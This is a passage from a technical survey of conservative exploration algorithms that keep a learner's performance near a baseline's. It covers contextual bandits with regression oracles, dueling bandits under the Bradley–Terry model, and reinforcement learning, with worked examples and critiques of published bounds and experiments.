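The margin replaces the confidence ellipsoid. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, if the squares of m errors add up to at most R, the errors add up to at most √(mR). The oracle's bound on squared errors therefore limits how far the sum of its predictions can be from the true total, even though any single prediction may be far off. The margin also covers the difference between the value averaged over the action probabilities and the value of the actions the algorithm drew. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* explains why this calibration of total costs does not work for pairwise comparisons.

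Before the first exploratory round, the printed test can accept a candidate that exceeds the cost limit, because m is zero and so the margin is also zero. Suppose the baseline's cost is 0.5 and an untrained oracle predicts 0.3 for everything. With α = 0.1 the limit is 0.55, so the candidate passes in round 1 even if its true cost is 1. Counting every candidate at the maximum cost of 1 would prevent this.

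After that the test is very cautious. For a list of 1,000 functions, Reg is 13.8, and with δ = 0.01 the margin after one exploratory round is 71. At a baseline cost of 0.5, covering that margin takes about 1,400 baseline rounds. After 10,000 exploratory rounds the margin is about 7,100. CLUCB2, which adds up the rewards received, needs a margin of 363 for the same number of rounds with σ = 1/2.

Deb and colleagues considered adding up the observed costs in the same way, but rejected the idea because they believed it would not let them control the number of fallback rounds. However, their proof bounds the regret of the exploratory actions, and the observed total exceeds the best policy's total only by that regret and the noise. This is enough to limit the fallback rounds. A test that used the observed costs and counted the candidate at a cost of 1 would also satisfy the constraint even when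 the true cost function lay outside F.

### The regret bound and the cost of conservatism

Write y_l for the baseline's lowest cost and Δ_l for its smallest gap to the best action. Deb and colleagues prove that, with high probability, C-SquareCB satisfies the constraint (apart from the gap in the first exploratory round) and has regret of at most order

√(KT·Reg(T)) + K·Reg(T)/(αy_l·(Δ_l + αy_l)),

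leaving out terms in log(1/δ). The second term is the cost of conservatism. The fallback rounds eventually stop for the same reason as with CLUCB, as long as Reg stays bounded.

This argument works only if γ grows with the number of exploratory rounds. If the learner fixed γ at the value tuned for all T rounds, the bound on its early losses would already be of order √(KT·Reg(T)), and the number of fallback rounds could grow with T.

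When the functions are linear, the regret added by conservatism is proportional to Kd, up to logarithms, compared with d² for CLUCB. With four actions and 100 features, Kd is 400 and d² is 10,000, so the oracle method can have the better bound even on linear problems if there are few actions. The constants are again far too large for planning. For the list of 1,000 functions, with four actions, a baseline cost of 0.5, a gap of 0.1 and α = 0.1, the upper bound on fallback rounds is about 22 million.

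Deb and colleagues also give a version for unknown baseline costs. As in the linear case, the regret added by the constraint no longer depends on Δ_l and is of order K·Reg(T)/(αy_l)². The modified test uses a noisy observation of the baseline's cost in every round, including rounds in which the learner plays something else. Under bandit feedback the learner doesn't see the baseline's cost in those rounds, so the company would need another source for it, such as unbiased estimates from old records.

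### C-FastCB: when the best policy costs little

Let L* be the total expected cost of the best policy. If that policy rarely fails, L* can be far below T. The algorithm C-FastCB has a regret bound that depends on L*. It builds on FastCB, which Foster and Krishnamurthy introduced in *Efficient First-Order Contextual Bandits* (2021).

C-FastCB changes two parts of C-SquareCB. Its oracle minimises the logarithmic loss

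y·log(1/ŷ) + (1 − y)·log(1/(1 − ŷ)),

which treats the difference between costs of 0.01 and 0.05 as more important than that between 0.51 and 0.55. The probability of an action other than the predicted best becomes

p_a = ŷ_min/(K·ŷ_min + γ·(ŷ_a − ŷ_min)).

With γ = 30 and predicted costs of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, the second action is now chosen with probability 5.6% instead of 16.7%. If all three predictions are 0.19 lower, that probability is only 0.3%, although the gaps are the same. The learner therefore explores little once it has found an action with almost no cost. In the 2021 paper's experiments, FastCB performed best overall, but the new probability rule alone improved results only marginally.

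The expected regret of C-FastCB is at most of order

√(K·L*·log L*·Reg_KL(T)) + K·Reg_KL(T)/(αy_l·(Δ_l + αy_l)),

up to a logarithmic factor in the second term, where Reg_KL is the oracle's regret in logarithmic loss. Suppose the best policy costs 0.01 per round and there are four actions. After 10,000 rounds L* is 100, and the first term is about 43, compared with 200 for C-SquareCB, ignoring the oracle's regret in both.

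But the second term does not shrink with L*, and it is large when the baseline is already good. If the baseline's loss is 0.05 per round and α = 0.1, the bound allows about 17,800 fallback rounds, again ignoring the oracle's regret. Each adds 0.04 to the regret, for a total of 711, whereas playing the baseline in all 10,000 rounds would add only 400.

The theorem also sets γ from the best policy's running total cost, which the learner does not know. In practice, Deb and colleagues tune γ or set it from the learner's observed costs instead. That substitute did well on most of their datasets, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

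### Fitting in a neural network

A neural network can serve as the oracle if it learns by online gradient descent, which adjusts the weights slightly after each observation to reduce the error. Earlier neural bandits such as NeuralUCB built confidence intervals instead. *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression* (Deb, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) shows that an adversary can choose contexts and rewards that make the regret bounds of these earlier methods grow in proportion to T. The 2025 paper therefore avoids those methods.

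The usual analysis of gradient descent on wide networks gives Reg(T) of order √T, and so bandit regret of order √K·T^(3/4). To reduce Reg(T) to order log T, the 2023 paper needs a loss with a single minimum, whereas many different weights let a wide network fit the same data. It adds a small random term to the network's output, which depends on how far the weights have moved from their starting values, and this makes the minimum unique. The conservative algorithms average about log T such randomised outputs. Their regret bounds then become

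√(KT·log T) + K·log T/(αy_l·(Δ_l + αy_l)) for C-SquareCB,

and √(K·L*·log L*·log T) plus K·log T and a similar cost of conservatism for C-FastCB.

The conditions are severe. Each layer must have at least order T⁵ units, which for T = 5,000 rounds is about 3 × 10¹⁸, ignoring constants. The network must also start from suitable random weights, and its neural tangent kernel, a matrix that compares how the network's outputs for different observations respond to changes in the weights, must be positive definite. If two identical visitors see the same page, the matrix has two identical rows and is not positive definite.

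Noise is a more basic problem. The 2023 proof relies on the network's ability to fit all T observed costs exactly, which makes the best total error in hindsight zero. Regret of order log T would then mean that the oracle's predictions, made before it sees each cost, have a total squared error of order log T even when the costs are noisy. No method can achieve this if each cost is a fair coin flip between 0 and 1, because every prediction then has an expected squared error of at least 1/4, so the expected total grows linearly with T. The bound can therefore hold only if the noise is negligible or if the constants it leaves out grow with T.

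### Experiments on classification data

Deb and colleagues tested both algorithms on six datasets from OpenML, a public collection: covertype, fashion, MagicTelescope, mushroom, Plants and shuttle. The learner assigned each item to a class, with a loss of 0.01 for a correct choice and 1 for a wrong one. After a wrong choice, it was not told the correct class. The baseline always chose the same class.

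In ten runs of 5,000 rounds, C-SquareCB and C-FastCB had lower regret than the linear method of Kazerouni and colleagues on every dataset, and C-FastCB beat C-SquareCB on some. Deb and colleagues also compared constraint violations on four of the datasets over 100 runs, with α between 0.02 and 0.1. The conservative algorithms satisfied the constraint, while the same algorithms without a safety test sometimes violated it.

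The networks in these tests differed greatly from those the theory assumes. They had two layers of width 100 and no random term, and Deb and colleagues tuned γ and the step size. Further tests with widths from 10 to 1,000 suggest that a practical network does not need the very large width the theorem requires.

The experiments must also have used a much smaller safety margin than the printed one. With two equally common classes, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the printed margin would allow only about 40 exploratory rounds out of 5,000, even with perfect predictions and the smallest Reg that the theorem permits, so regret would be about 2,450. On the mushroom data, which have two classes, the plotted regret of C-SquareCB is around 200 at most. The absence of violations is therefore evidence for a tuned version of the algorithm rather than the version in the theorem.

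The baseline was also easy to match. With ten equally common classes, always choosing the same class and choosing at random both have an average cost of 0.901. Exploration therefore does no worse than the baseline on average, although an unlucky start can still break the constraint. The linear method had a separate set of weights for each class, so on the fashion images, with 784 pixels and ten classes, it had to estimate 7,840 weights in 5,000 rounds. Its high regret may be due as much to the number of weights as to the true costs not being linear.

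### What takes the place of linearity

C-SquareCB and C-FastCB replace the assumption of linear rewards with the assumptions that the true cost function lies in the chosen class and that the user knows a valid bound on the oracle's error. A larger class is more likely to contain the true function, but it usually raises the error bound, which increases the safety margin and the regret.

If the function class is slightly wrong, SquareCB's performance declines gradually. Foster and Rakhlin show that when no mean cost is more than ε away from the best function in the class, SquareCB loses at most an extra 5ε√K per round, provided γ is set to account for the error. The safety test doesn't account for this error. If predictions are always too low by ε, they understate the total cost by ε·m after m exploratory rounds, while the test's margin grows only like √m, so a long enough run can break the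 constraint.

Both γ and the safety margin depend on the error bound, so the user needs a number for it. For a finite list of functions, the user can take 2·log of the list's length. For a neural network, the theory gives only an order of growth, log T, with unspecified constants, so the user cannot calculate the margin.

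## Learning from comparisons instead of rewards

The methods so far need a number for every outcome, such as revenue or a cost. People find it hard to supply such numbers consistently, because one person's 4 out of 5 may be another's 3. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 experts to rate 150 Chinese paintings from 1 to 5 and to compare them in pairs. Agreement between the experts' rankings was 0.795 when the rankings came from comparisons and 0.697 when they came from ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. The comparisons took about twelve times as many judgments, but their advantage remained when Zhao and colleagues equalised the number of judgments.

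Search engines, recommender systems and developers of language models often ask people which of two options they prefer. A dueling bandit is a learner that shows a user two items in each round and observes only which one the user prefers. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, October 2026) adds a baseline constraint to this problem.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model gives every item x a hidden utility f(x). The chance that x beats y depends on the difference between their utilities:

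p(f(x) − f(y)), where p(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose Zonlex can show visitors three offers:

| Offer | Utility | Chance of beating the discount | Chance of beating free delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free delivery | 2 | 73.1% | 50% |
| Discount | 1 | 50% | 26.9% |
| Gift | 0 | 26.9% | 11.9% |

If the utilities were 102, 101 and 100, every percentage in the table would be the same. Comparisons therefore cannot reveal the general level of the utilities, however many are collected. They do reveal the spread, since doubling all three utilities would raise the 73.1% to 88.1%. The model also rules out cycles, in which users prefer free delivery to the discount, the discount to the gift, and the gift to free delivery.

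A percentage limit on utility would mean little without a known zero point, so *Conservative Dueling Bandits* applies the limit to an item's score, its probability of beating the best item available in that round. The last column of the table lists these scores, and the best item always scores 1/2.

Write s(x) for the score of x, and let x_i and y_i be the items shown in round i and b_i the baseline's item. The constraint requires

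Σ max{s(x_i), s(y_i)} ≥ (1 − α)·Σ s(b_i), with both sums running over rounds 1 to t, for every t.

If the discount is the baseline and α = 0.1, the better item in each pair must score at least 24.2% on average. An item with exactly that score has a utility 0.14 below the discount's. For other baselines, a 10% lower score lowers utility by between 0.11 and 0.20, so the limit allows a roughly fixed drop in utility, not a 10% drop in a quantity a company would recognise.

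### Should only the better item count?

The constraint counts only the score of the better item in each pair. Zonlex could show the discount next to the gift in every round, and each pair would score 26.9%, the same as the discount alone. If the constraint used the average of the two scores, each pair would score 19.4% and break the limit.

Whether the worse item matters depends on how people use the pair. *Dueling Bandits with Weak Regret* (Chen and Frazier, 2017) describes a food delivery app that recommends restaurants. A user who finds a favourite restaurant in the list isn't harmed by a worse one beside it. But when a search engine tests two ranking algorithms, it merges their results into one list, so a poor algorithm fills part of the list with poor results even if the other algorithm is the best. The constraint therefore suits the app better than the search engine.

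The regret in *Conservative Dueling Bandits* does count both items, because it is the best item's utility minus the average utility of the pair. Showing the discount with the gift has a regret of 1.5, and the regret is zero only when both items have the highest utility. A learner with low regret must therefore eventually stop including poor items in its pairs, but the constraint doesn't protect the users who see them before then.

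### Why CLUCB's safety test fails

Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, point out that ratings carry information about the average utility of all items, but that this information does not help to rank them. A learner that only has to find the best items therefore does not need it, but a budget on total utility depends on that average.

CLUCB, the linear algorithm of Kazerouni and colleagues, estimates the value of all past exploration using the weights in its confidence ellipsoid that make that value lowest. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* studies the same setup with an ellipsoid built from comparisons instead of rewards. The learner even knows the baseline's exact utility in each round.

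In the counterexample, each round offers two items with features (1, u), where u is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. For α = 0.1 the true weights are (0.5, 0.225), so an item's utility is 0.5 + 0.225u. The baseline always picks the item with the smaller u, which is the worse of the two, so every pair the learner could show is safe.

Comparing an item with u = 0.8 to one with u = 0.3 gives information about the difference in their features, which is (0, 0.5). The leading 1 cancels in every comparison, so the weight 0.225 can be learned from the data but the weight 0.5 never can, and regularisation sets its estimate to zero. If the ellipsoid contains the true weights, it must also contain (0, 0.225), which has the same second weight and a first weight closer to the estimate. With those weights, no item has a utility above 0.225, although every item's true utility is at least 0.5. Knowing that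 utilities lie between 0 and 1 would not rule out those weights.

If the learner explores only by showing the better item twice, an average exploratory round counts for at most 0.15 in CLUCB's test, while the constraint requires about 0.52. A fallback round adds about 0.06 to the budget, so it takes more than six fallback rounds to make up the shortfall from each exploratory round. This ratio never improves, because no comparison can raise the estimate of the first weight.

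The paper proves that if the ellipsoid is valid, the learner falls back in at least 45% of rounds, whatever rule it uses to pick candidates. With high probability, its regret then grows in proportion to T. The proven rate of regret is only 0.0014 per round, but a learner that compares the baseline with itself in six out of seven rounds would lose about 0.065 per round.

The failure comes from how the test calculates utility. Since the learner knows the baseline's utility, it could write each pair's utility as the baseline's utility plus a difference, and apply the worst case only to the difference. The unknown level would then cancel, and the paper confirms that such a test is valid. But a company that collects only comparisons is unlikely to know its baseline's absolute utility, and a constraint on scores does not require it.

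### MaxInP-BC

For linear utilities, *Conservative Dueling Bandits* proposes the algorithm MaxInP-BC. It builds on MaxInP, an unconstrained method introduced by Saha and Gopalan (2020) in *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*. MaxInP shows the two items whose comparison is most uncertain among those that may still be the best, and both can turn out to be poor.

MaxInP-BC keeps a pessimistic estimate Z of the budget, which starts at zero. In each round it does the following:

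1. It fits the weights to all past comparisons and builds a confidence ellipsoid of radius β, in which the difference x − y between two items' features takes the place of a single item's features.
2. It calls an item promising unless some other item is better for every set of weights in the ellipsoid.
3. It takes as its candidate the pair of promising items with the largest width w, the measure of uncertainty from the linear section, applied to x − y.
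4. It computes c = 2βw, or the largest possible difference in utility if that is smaller. No promising item can be more than c below the best one.
5. If Z + 1/2 − c/4 − (1 − α)·s(b) is at least 0, it shows the candidate pair, and this value becomes the new Z.
6. Otherwise it shows the baseline item b with the promising item whose comparison to b has the largest width, and adds α·s(b) to Z.

Step 4 works because a valid ellipsoid never excludes the best item. The estimated lead of the best item over any promising item is at most β times the width of that comparison, or the item would not be promising. The estimate can be wrong by up to the same amount, so the true lead is at most 2β times the width. That width is at most w because both items are promising.

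Step 5 turns the utility gap c into a score. The best item scores 1/2, and the curve p has a slope of at most 1/4, so an item whose utility is within c of the best scores at least 1/2 − c/4. In the Zonlex example, the limit is 24.2%. A candidate pair with c = 2 has a guaranteed score of 0, so it uses 0.242 of the budget. Each fallback round adds 0.027, so the learner needs nine of them before it can try such a pair. Once c falls below about 1.03, candidate pairs add to the budget.

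The linear bound 1/2 − c/4 is more pessimistic than necessary. It gives 0 for an item 2 below the best, while the item's actual score is p(−2), or 11.9%. Using p(−c) in the test instead would cut the number of fallback rounds from nine to five without affecting the proof.

### A fallback round that still teaches something

When feedback comes from comparisons, a learner that falls back on the baseline alone has to compare it with itself. Either side wins with probability one half whatever the utilities are, so the learner builds up budget but learns nothing.

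The constraint counts only the better item, so any pair that contains the baseline is safe, and MaxInP-BC can choose the other item for the information it provides. If the rejected candidate pair has width w, the resulting comparison has width at least w/2. By the triangle inequality, the widths of the two pairs formed by matching the baseline with each candidate add up to at least w, so at least one of them is w/2 or more.

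This also shows how weak the constraint is. A learner could satisfy it even with α = 0 by exploring only with pairs that contain the baseline, and would still get comparisons at least half as wide. A positive α only lets the learner show two unproven items together. Early on, when almost every item is promising, nothing prevents the partner from being terrible.

### The regret bound and its proof

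Let Δ_h be the largest utility gap between the best item and the baseline, and let s_l = p(−Δ_h), the lowest score the baseline can have. With probability at least 1 − δ, MaxInP-BC satisfies the constraint in every round and has regret of at most order

d√T/κ + Δ_h·d²/(κ²·α²·s_l²),

up to logarithmic factors. Here κ is the smallest slope of the curve p over the possible range of utility differences.

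Safety follows from the steps above because, if the ellipsoid is valid, the true budget grows by at least as much as Z in every round, and Z never becomes negative.

To limit the fallback rounds, the proof adds up the values of c over all rounds. As in the analysis of CLUCB, the squared widths of the comparisons shown add up to at most order d·log t. The sum of the c's is therefore at most some G(t) of order d√t/κ, up to logarithms. The sum includes the rejected candidates, because the fallback comparison is at least half as wide. Before the deduction of c/4, every round adds at least α·s_l to the budget. If the safety test fails in round τ, it follows that

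α·s_l·τ < G(τ)/4.

The left side eventually outgrows the right, so the fallback rounds end. The regret bound follows because a candidate pair has regret at most c and a fallback pair has regret at most (Δ_h + c)/2.

The factor 1/α² is larger than necessary when the baseline is clearly below the best item. The proof counts only α/2 for each candidate round before deductions, which is accurate when the baseline is itself the best item. A weaker baseline leaves a margin of at least 1/2 − s(b), and a proof that keeps this margin shows that the number of fallback rounds grows like 1/α, as for CLUCB.

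The constants are enormous, as they are for the other algorithms. In the two-feature counterexample, with λ = 1 and δ = 0.01, the theorem rules out fallback rounds only after about 320 million rounds.

Much of this comes from κ. An item whose utility is 5 higher than another's wins 99.3% of their comparisons, and one whose utility is 6 higher wins 99.8%, so telling these cases apart takes many comparisons. 1/κ² grows exponentially with the range of utilities, from 26 when they differ by at most 1 to about 22,600 when they differ by at most 5. In *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) remove this growth from the main term of the regret by comparing the item that currently looks best with an optimistically chosen opponent. The exponential factor remains only in a term that grows with log T. Their algorithm has no baseline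 constraint.

As described, MaxInP-BC also requires the value of s(b), the baseline's chance of beating the best item, even though the learner has not yet identified that item. The theorem still holds in full if the learner instead uses bounds on s(b), with 1/2 as the upper bound when it tests a candidate and s_l as the lower bound when it credits a fallback round. The company then only has to know how far below the best item its baseline could be.

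### When utilities are not linear

BTIGW-BC handles general utilities with a regression oracle that predicts comparison outcomes. It extends BT-IGW, a method from *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (2023), and draws both items independently by inverse gap weighting.

C-SquareCB, the corresponding algorithm for numerical costs, checks the constraint by adding up the oracle's predictions. This does not work for comparisons. Suppose the learner keeps showing two equally good items, and the oracle correctly predicts that each wins half the time. The oracle may still be wrong about how far both are below the best item. In the paper's example, their true score is 1/4, but the oracle's utilities imply 2/5. If the baseline scores 2/5 and α = 1/4, the required score is 3/10, so the learner would accept a pair whose true score is too low. The error in the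 total grows by 0.15 per round, and comparing these two items again cannot reveal it because the oracle already predicts those outcomes correctly.

BTIGW-BC instead relies on a known bound, G(t), on the total regret of all candidate pairs up to round t. This bound follows from the oracle's guarantee and the way the learner draws items. A pair's score is at least 1/2 minus a quarter of its regret, so the learner credits each candidate round with 1/2 − (1 − α)·s(b) and each fallback round with α·s(b), and shows a new candidate pair only if the credits total at least G(t)/4. In a fallback round, it shows the baseline with one item drawn by inverse gap weighting, and the oracle also learns from that comparison.

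With K items per round, the regret is at most of order

√(KT·A) + Δ_h·K·A/(α²·s_l²), where A = Reg_log(T)/κ + 1/κ²,

up to logarithmic factors. Reg_log(T) is the oracle's regret in logarithmic loss. If it grows more slowly than T, so does the learner's regret, and the fallback rounds come to an end.

### Experiments with tuned algorithms

The simulations in *Conservative Dueling Bandits* ran for 10,000 rounds on 50 random problems per setting. The linear problems had 50 items with ten features, and α was 0.05. The general problems had 40 items with utilities from a list of 64 quadratic functions, and α was 0.02. The safety ratio is the learner's total score divided by the baseline's, so it must stay at or above 1 − α. The table gives the lowest value of this ratio after averaging over the 50 problems.

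| Algorithm | Lowest average safety ratio | Required | Regret relative to the unconstrained algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxInP | 0.839 | 0.95 | 1 |
| MaxInP-BC | 0.991 | 0.95 | 1.39 |
| Baseline only, linear | 1 | 0.95 | 4.9 |
| BT-IGW | 0.862 | 0.98 | 1 |
| BTIGW-BC | 1.014 | 0.98 | 2.69 |
| Baseline only, general | 1 | 0.98 | 6.6 |

The unconstrained algorithms violated the constraint only at the start, MaxInP for about 100 rounds and BT-IGW for about 190. BTIGW-BC never fell behind the baseline on average, although the constraint allowed a 2% loss. Its regret was no higher than BT-IGW's when α was at least 0.05 or when there were only ten items.

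These results do not test the theorems, because the experimenters ran the algorithms with settings the proofs don't allow. They gave MaxInP-BC a twentieth of the β that its proof requires, and for BTIGW-BC they scaled down G(t), among other quantities. With the published constants and 40 items, G(t)/4 is more than the credits the learner could have earned in 10,000 rounds, so the learner would never have shown a candidate pair.

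The experimenters tuned the settings on a separate set of random problems, choosing those with the lowest regret among the ones that satisfied the constraint. The experiments therefore show that suitable settings exist and carry over to similar problems, but a company would have to find them without first breaking the limit on its own users. Some of the 50 individual runs may also have fallen below the limit even though the average ratio was above it.

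## When actions change what happens next: reinforcement learning

The algorithms so far assume that an action affects only the current round. But running a machine too fast today may cause it to break down tomorrow. Reinforcement learning deals with problems where actions have later effects, usually through a model called a Markov decision process (MDP). In each step, the learner observes a state, such as the condition of the machine, and picks an action. The action brings a reward and determines the probability of each next state. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. In episodic problems, the process restarts after H steps, and a policy's value is its expected total reward over one episode. In continuing problems, the process never restarts, and the usual measure is the long-run average reward per step.

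### Why returning to the baseline may not restore the budget

Suppose a factory has a machine that is either sound or worn. The baseline policy always runs it at normal speed. A sound machine then earns 0.5 per day and stays sound. A worn machine earns 0.1 per day and has a one-in-ten chance each night of becoming sound again. Running a sound machine at high speed earns 0.8 that day but leaves it worn. With α = 0.1, the factory must average at least 0.45 per day.

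A bandit's safety test covers only the reward of the next action, so it would allow high speed on the first day, which adds 0.35 to the budget. The factory then returns to the baseline policy, but the machine is worn and the budget falls by 0.35 the next day. On average, the budget keeps falling for 20 days, to about −2.2, and takes 73 days to return to zero. To try high speed safely for one day, the factory would first have to build up its budget for 44 days. It could calculate this only if it already knew how slowly a worn machine recovers.

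### Which performance to compare

Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, considered several ways to apply the baseline constraint to continuing problems. One is to compare the long-run averages of the policies the learner chooses with the baseline's. But a policy's early earnings can differ greatly from its long-run average. Suppose a policy rebuilds the machine for 30 days, earning nothing, and then earns 0.6 every day. Its long-run average is 0.6, so the constraint would permit it from the first day. A learner that abandoned the policy after 30 days would be credited with 18 (30 days at 0.6) but would have earned nothing.

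As in bandits, comparing the rewards actually received with the baseline's is too strict, because even the best policy can have an unlucky run. Garcelon and colleagues object that adding a slack of order √t to allow for bad luck would loosen the constraint over time, although the loss the constraint already permits grows faster than √t.

A third possibility is to average over everything the learner might have done in other runs. The learner sees only one run, so it would have to simulate its own learning in an estimated MDP, and the estimation errors would add up over time.

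Garcelon and colleagues therefore hold fixed the sequence of policies that the learner actually chose and average only over the randomness of the environment:

E[reward over t steps with the chosen policies] ≥ (1 − α)·E[reward over t steps with the baseline policy], for every t.

Both sides of the constraint start from the same initial state. In the machine example, the right-hand side is computed for a machine that has been sound all along, so the constraint includes the full damage from a day at high speed. The left-hand side uses the average recovery time, so a lucky early repair does not change it.

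### A safety test for continuing problems

Their algorithm, CUCRL2, adds a safety test to UCRL2, a standard optimistic algorithm. It works in phases and follows a single policy throughout each phase. At the start of a phase it does the following:

1. It estimates the mean rewards and transition probabilities, with confidence intervals. Together, these intervals define a set of plausible MDPs.
2. It takes as its candidate the policy with the highest long-run average in any plausible MDP.
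3. It computes the candidate's lowest long-run average g over the same set, and its span s, which is the largest difference in total reward that the starting state can make.
4. It credits every past phase of T steps with T·g − s, using the values of g and s for the policy played in that phase. It then adds a pessimistic value for the candidate's phase.
5. If the total is at least (1 − α) times the most that the baseline could have earned, it plays the candidate. Otherwise it plays the baseline policy for the whole phase.

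To find g, the algorithm starts with a value of zero for every state. It repeatedly replaces each value with the lowest plausible reward of the policy's action plus the lowest plausible average value of the next state. The increase per repetition approaches g, and the final differences between the states' values give the span. The algorithm takes both numbers as known for the baseline policy.

A phase ends when the learner has about doubled its observations of some action in some state, or when the phase is one step longer than the previous one. The safety test uses this length limit to determine how long a bad candidate could stay in control.

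The deduction of s covers the possibility that a phase begins in a bad state, but it makes the test very cautious. Under the baseline policy, a worn machine loses 0.4 a day for ten days on average, so the span is 4. A baseline phase adds 0.05 per day, so it has to last more than 80 days before it increases the estimated budget at all. If phases last 1, 2, 3 days and so on, the first trial of an unknown policy has to wait about 16,000 days. Consecutive baseline phases are really one long phase, and deducting the span only once for all of them would cut the wait to less than 500 days. (The printed test also omits the factor 1 − α for past phases, in which case baseline phases would never add to the budget. The proof includes it.)

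The proof allows the number of fallback steps to grow like √T, whereas in bandits it stays constant or grows logarithmically. This is partly because the number of phases also grows like √T, and the test subtracts a span for each phase. Total regret is still of order √T, as for UCRL2, but the fallback steps add a term of order √T/α.

The theorem also requires that every policy eventually visits every state. The machine violates this condition because it never wears out if it always runs at normal speed. The bound depends on the longest average time that any policy takes to get from one state to another, whereas UCRL2's bound depends only on the time that the fastest policy takes. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether conservative learning requires the stronger condition.

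In the main experiment, a shop decided how much stock to order each month. The best policy had a long-run average of 0.603 and the baseline 0.565. Over 70,000 steps and 100 runs, CUCRL2 first followed the baseline, then alternated, and finally behaved like UCRL2. It never violated the constraint, while UCRL2 often did in the first 15,000 steps. In every phase, CUCRL2 re-evaluated its past policies with the latest data. This makes the test less pessimistic, but the proof does not cover it. In a maintenance problem with 121 states and α = 0.001, UCRL2 violated the constraint 53% of the time during the first 140,000 steps and caused several complete system failures, while CUCRL2 again had no violations.

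### When every episode starts afresh

Episodes make the problem much easier, because the damage from an experiment ends when the process restarts. Each policy then works like an arm of a bandit, with its value as the mean reward. If V_j is the value of the policy in episode j and V₀ that of the baseline, the constraint is

V₁ + … + V_k ≥ (1 − α)·k·V₀ for every episode k.

With 12 states, four actions and ten steps, there are 4¹²⁰ deterministic policies, far too many to test separately. But all policies face the same transition probabilities, so data from one help to evaluate the others. CUCB-VI, the episodic algorithm of Garcelon and colleagues, calculates lower bounds on a policy's value, working backwards from the last step. In each state, it takes the estimated reward of the policy's action, subtracts a margin for uncertainty, and adds the estimated average of the lower bounds one step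 later. The bound in the starting state is for the policy's value over the whole episode.

The number of fallback episodes now grows only logarithmically. In a small grid world with a trap, ten steps per episode and α = 0.05, the unconstrained algorithm violated the constraint in 83% of the first 300 episodes.

### From any learner to a conservative one

Yang and colleagues extend the budget calculation that they used for BudgetFirst to reinforcement learning. Take any ordinary learner whose regret after t episodes is at most C√t, and let Δ₀ be the gap between the best policy's value and V₀. As in bandits, the cost of conservatism is then of order

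C²·Δ₀/(αV₀·(αV₀ + Δ₀)).

Only C depends on the type of problem. The lower bounds have the same form, with C replaced by the smallest constant that any ordinary learner is known to need. The table leaves out constants and logarithms:

| Problem | C² for a known algorithm | C² in the lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| K separate arms | K | K |
| Linear bandit, d features | d² | d² |
| MDP with S states and A actions | H³SA | H³SA |
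| MDP with linear structure, d features | d³H⁴ | d²H³ |

To prove the lower bounds, Yang and colleagues remove the baseline episodes from a conservative learner's run. The remaining episodes form the run of an ordinary learner, which on some problem must have regret of at least C√t after t exploratory episodes. By the same calculation as for BudgetFirst, the conservative learner needs a budget of at least C²/(4(αV₀ + Δ₀)) at some point. It must build up this budget through baseline episodes, each of which adds αV₀ to the budget and Δ₀ to the regret.

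This argument assumes that baseline episodes reveal nothing. Yang and colleagues treat the baseline in their appendix as an outside option that gives a fixed reward and immediately ends the episode. But a factory's existing policy runs on the same machines the learner wants to understand, so its records may be informative. The lower bound does not rule out a learner using those records to explore less.

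In the earlier bound for CUCB-VI, the factor in place of C² is H⁵S²A, which is larger than necessary by a factor of SH². For example, take ten states, four actions and 20 steps per episode, with V₀ = 10, Δ₀ = 2 and α = 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the CUCB-VI bound is about 430 million fallback episodes, and the improved bound is about 107,000.

A learner that does not know Δ₀ needs lower bounds on the values of its policies, as in Conservative UCB. Yang and colleagues' general method, LCBCE, lets the ordinary learner play its next policy if these lower bounds and the baseline's contribution satisfy the constraint. (The printed pseudocode has the comparison the wrong way round, so that saving would make exploration less likely.)

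Their proof for MDPs has a gap. In each state, the printed lower bound uses the action with the highest pessimistic value, but the learner may play a different one. Suppose action A's reward is between 0.49 and 0.51 and action B's is between 0.1 and 0.7. An optimistic learner plays B, whose reward could be as low as 0.1, but the formula gives a lower bound of 0.49. The backward calculation of Garcelon and colleagues avoids this error because it follows the policy the learner plays, but their margins are wider.

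### Meeting the requirement in every episode

*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) constructs a sharp lower bound on the value of the policy the learner plays. It uses this bound to enforce a stricter constraint, which requires every episode's policy to have a value of at least V₀ − κ. Setting κ = αV₀ gives the per-round baseline constraint, with episodes as rounds. The paper's example is a robot that must not damage itself while learning to walk.

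Under this constraint, the learner cannot use good performance in earlier episodes to offset worse performance later. So when the optimistic policy fails the safety test, their algorithm, StepMix, plays a random mixture of policies that lie between the optimistic policy and the baseline. As with the bandit algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues, the constraint applies to performance averaged over the learner's own random choices, so a single episode can still go badly.

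StepMix's regret over K episodes is of order √(H³SAK) + H³SA·Δ₀/κ², up to logarithmic factors. The second term is larger than Yang and colleagues' lower bound by a factor of (κ + Δ₀)/κ, although Li and colleagues describe this factor as a small constant. In the example with V₀ = 10 and Δ₀ = 2, it is 3 for α = 0.1 but 21 for α = 0.01. If the company has only records from its existing policy, the algorithm can first learn an approximately safe policy from them, provided there are enough.

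*Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) instead uses a method that can switch policies within an episode. The learner follows an optimistic policy until it has used up that episode's exploration budget, then follows a conservative one. The algorithm estimates this conservative policy from all data so far, so the standard rises as the learner improves.

### Testing a new policy on old episodes

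All these tests estimate transition probabilities, which is impractical when the state is a camera image or a list of continuous measurements. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) estimates a policy's value directly from episodes that other policies produced. It uses importance sampling, which weights each episode by its probability under the policy being evaluated divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. The transition probabilities cancel in this ratio, so the learner only needs to know how likely each policy was to choose the recorded actions.

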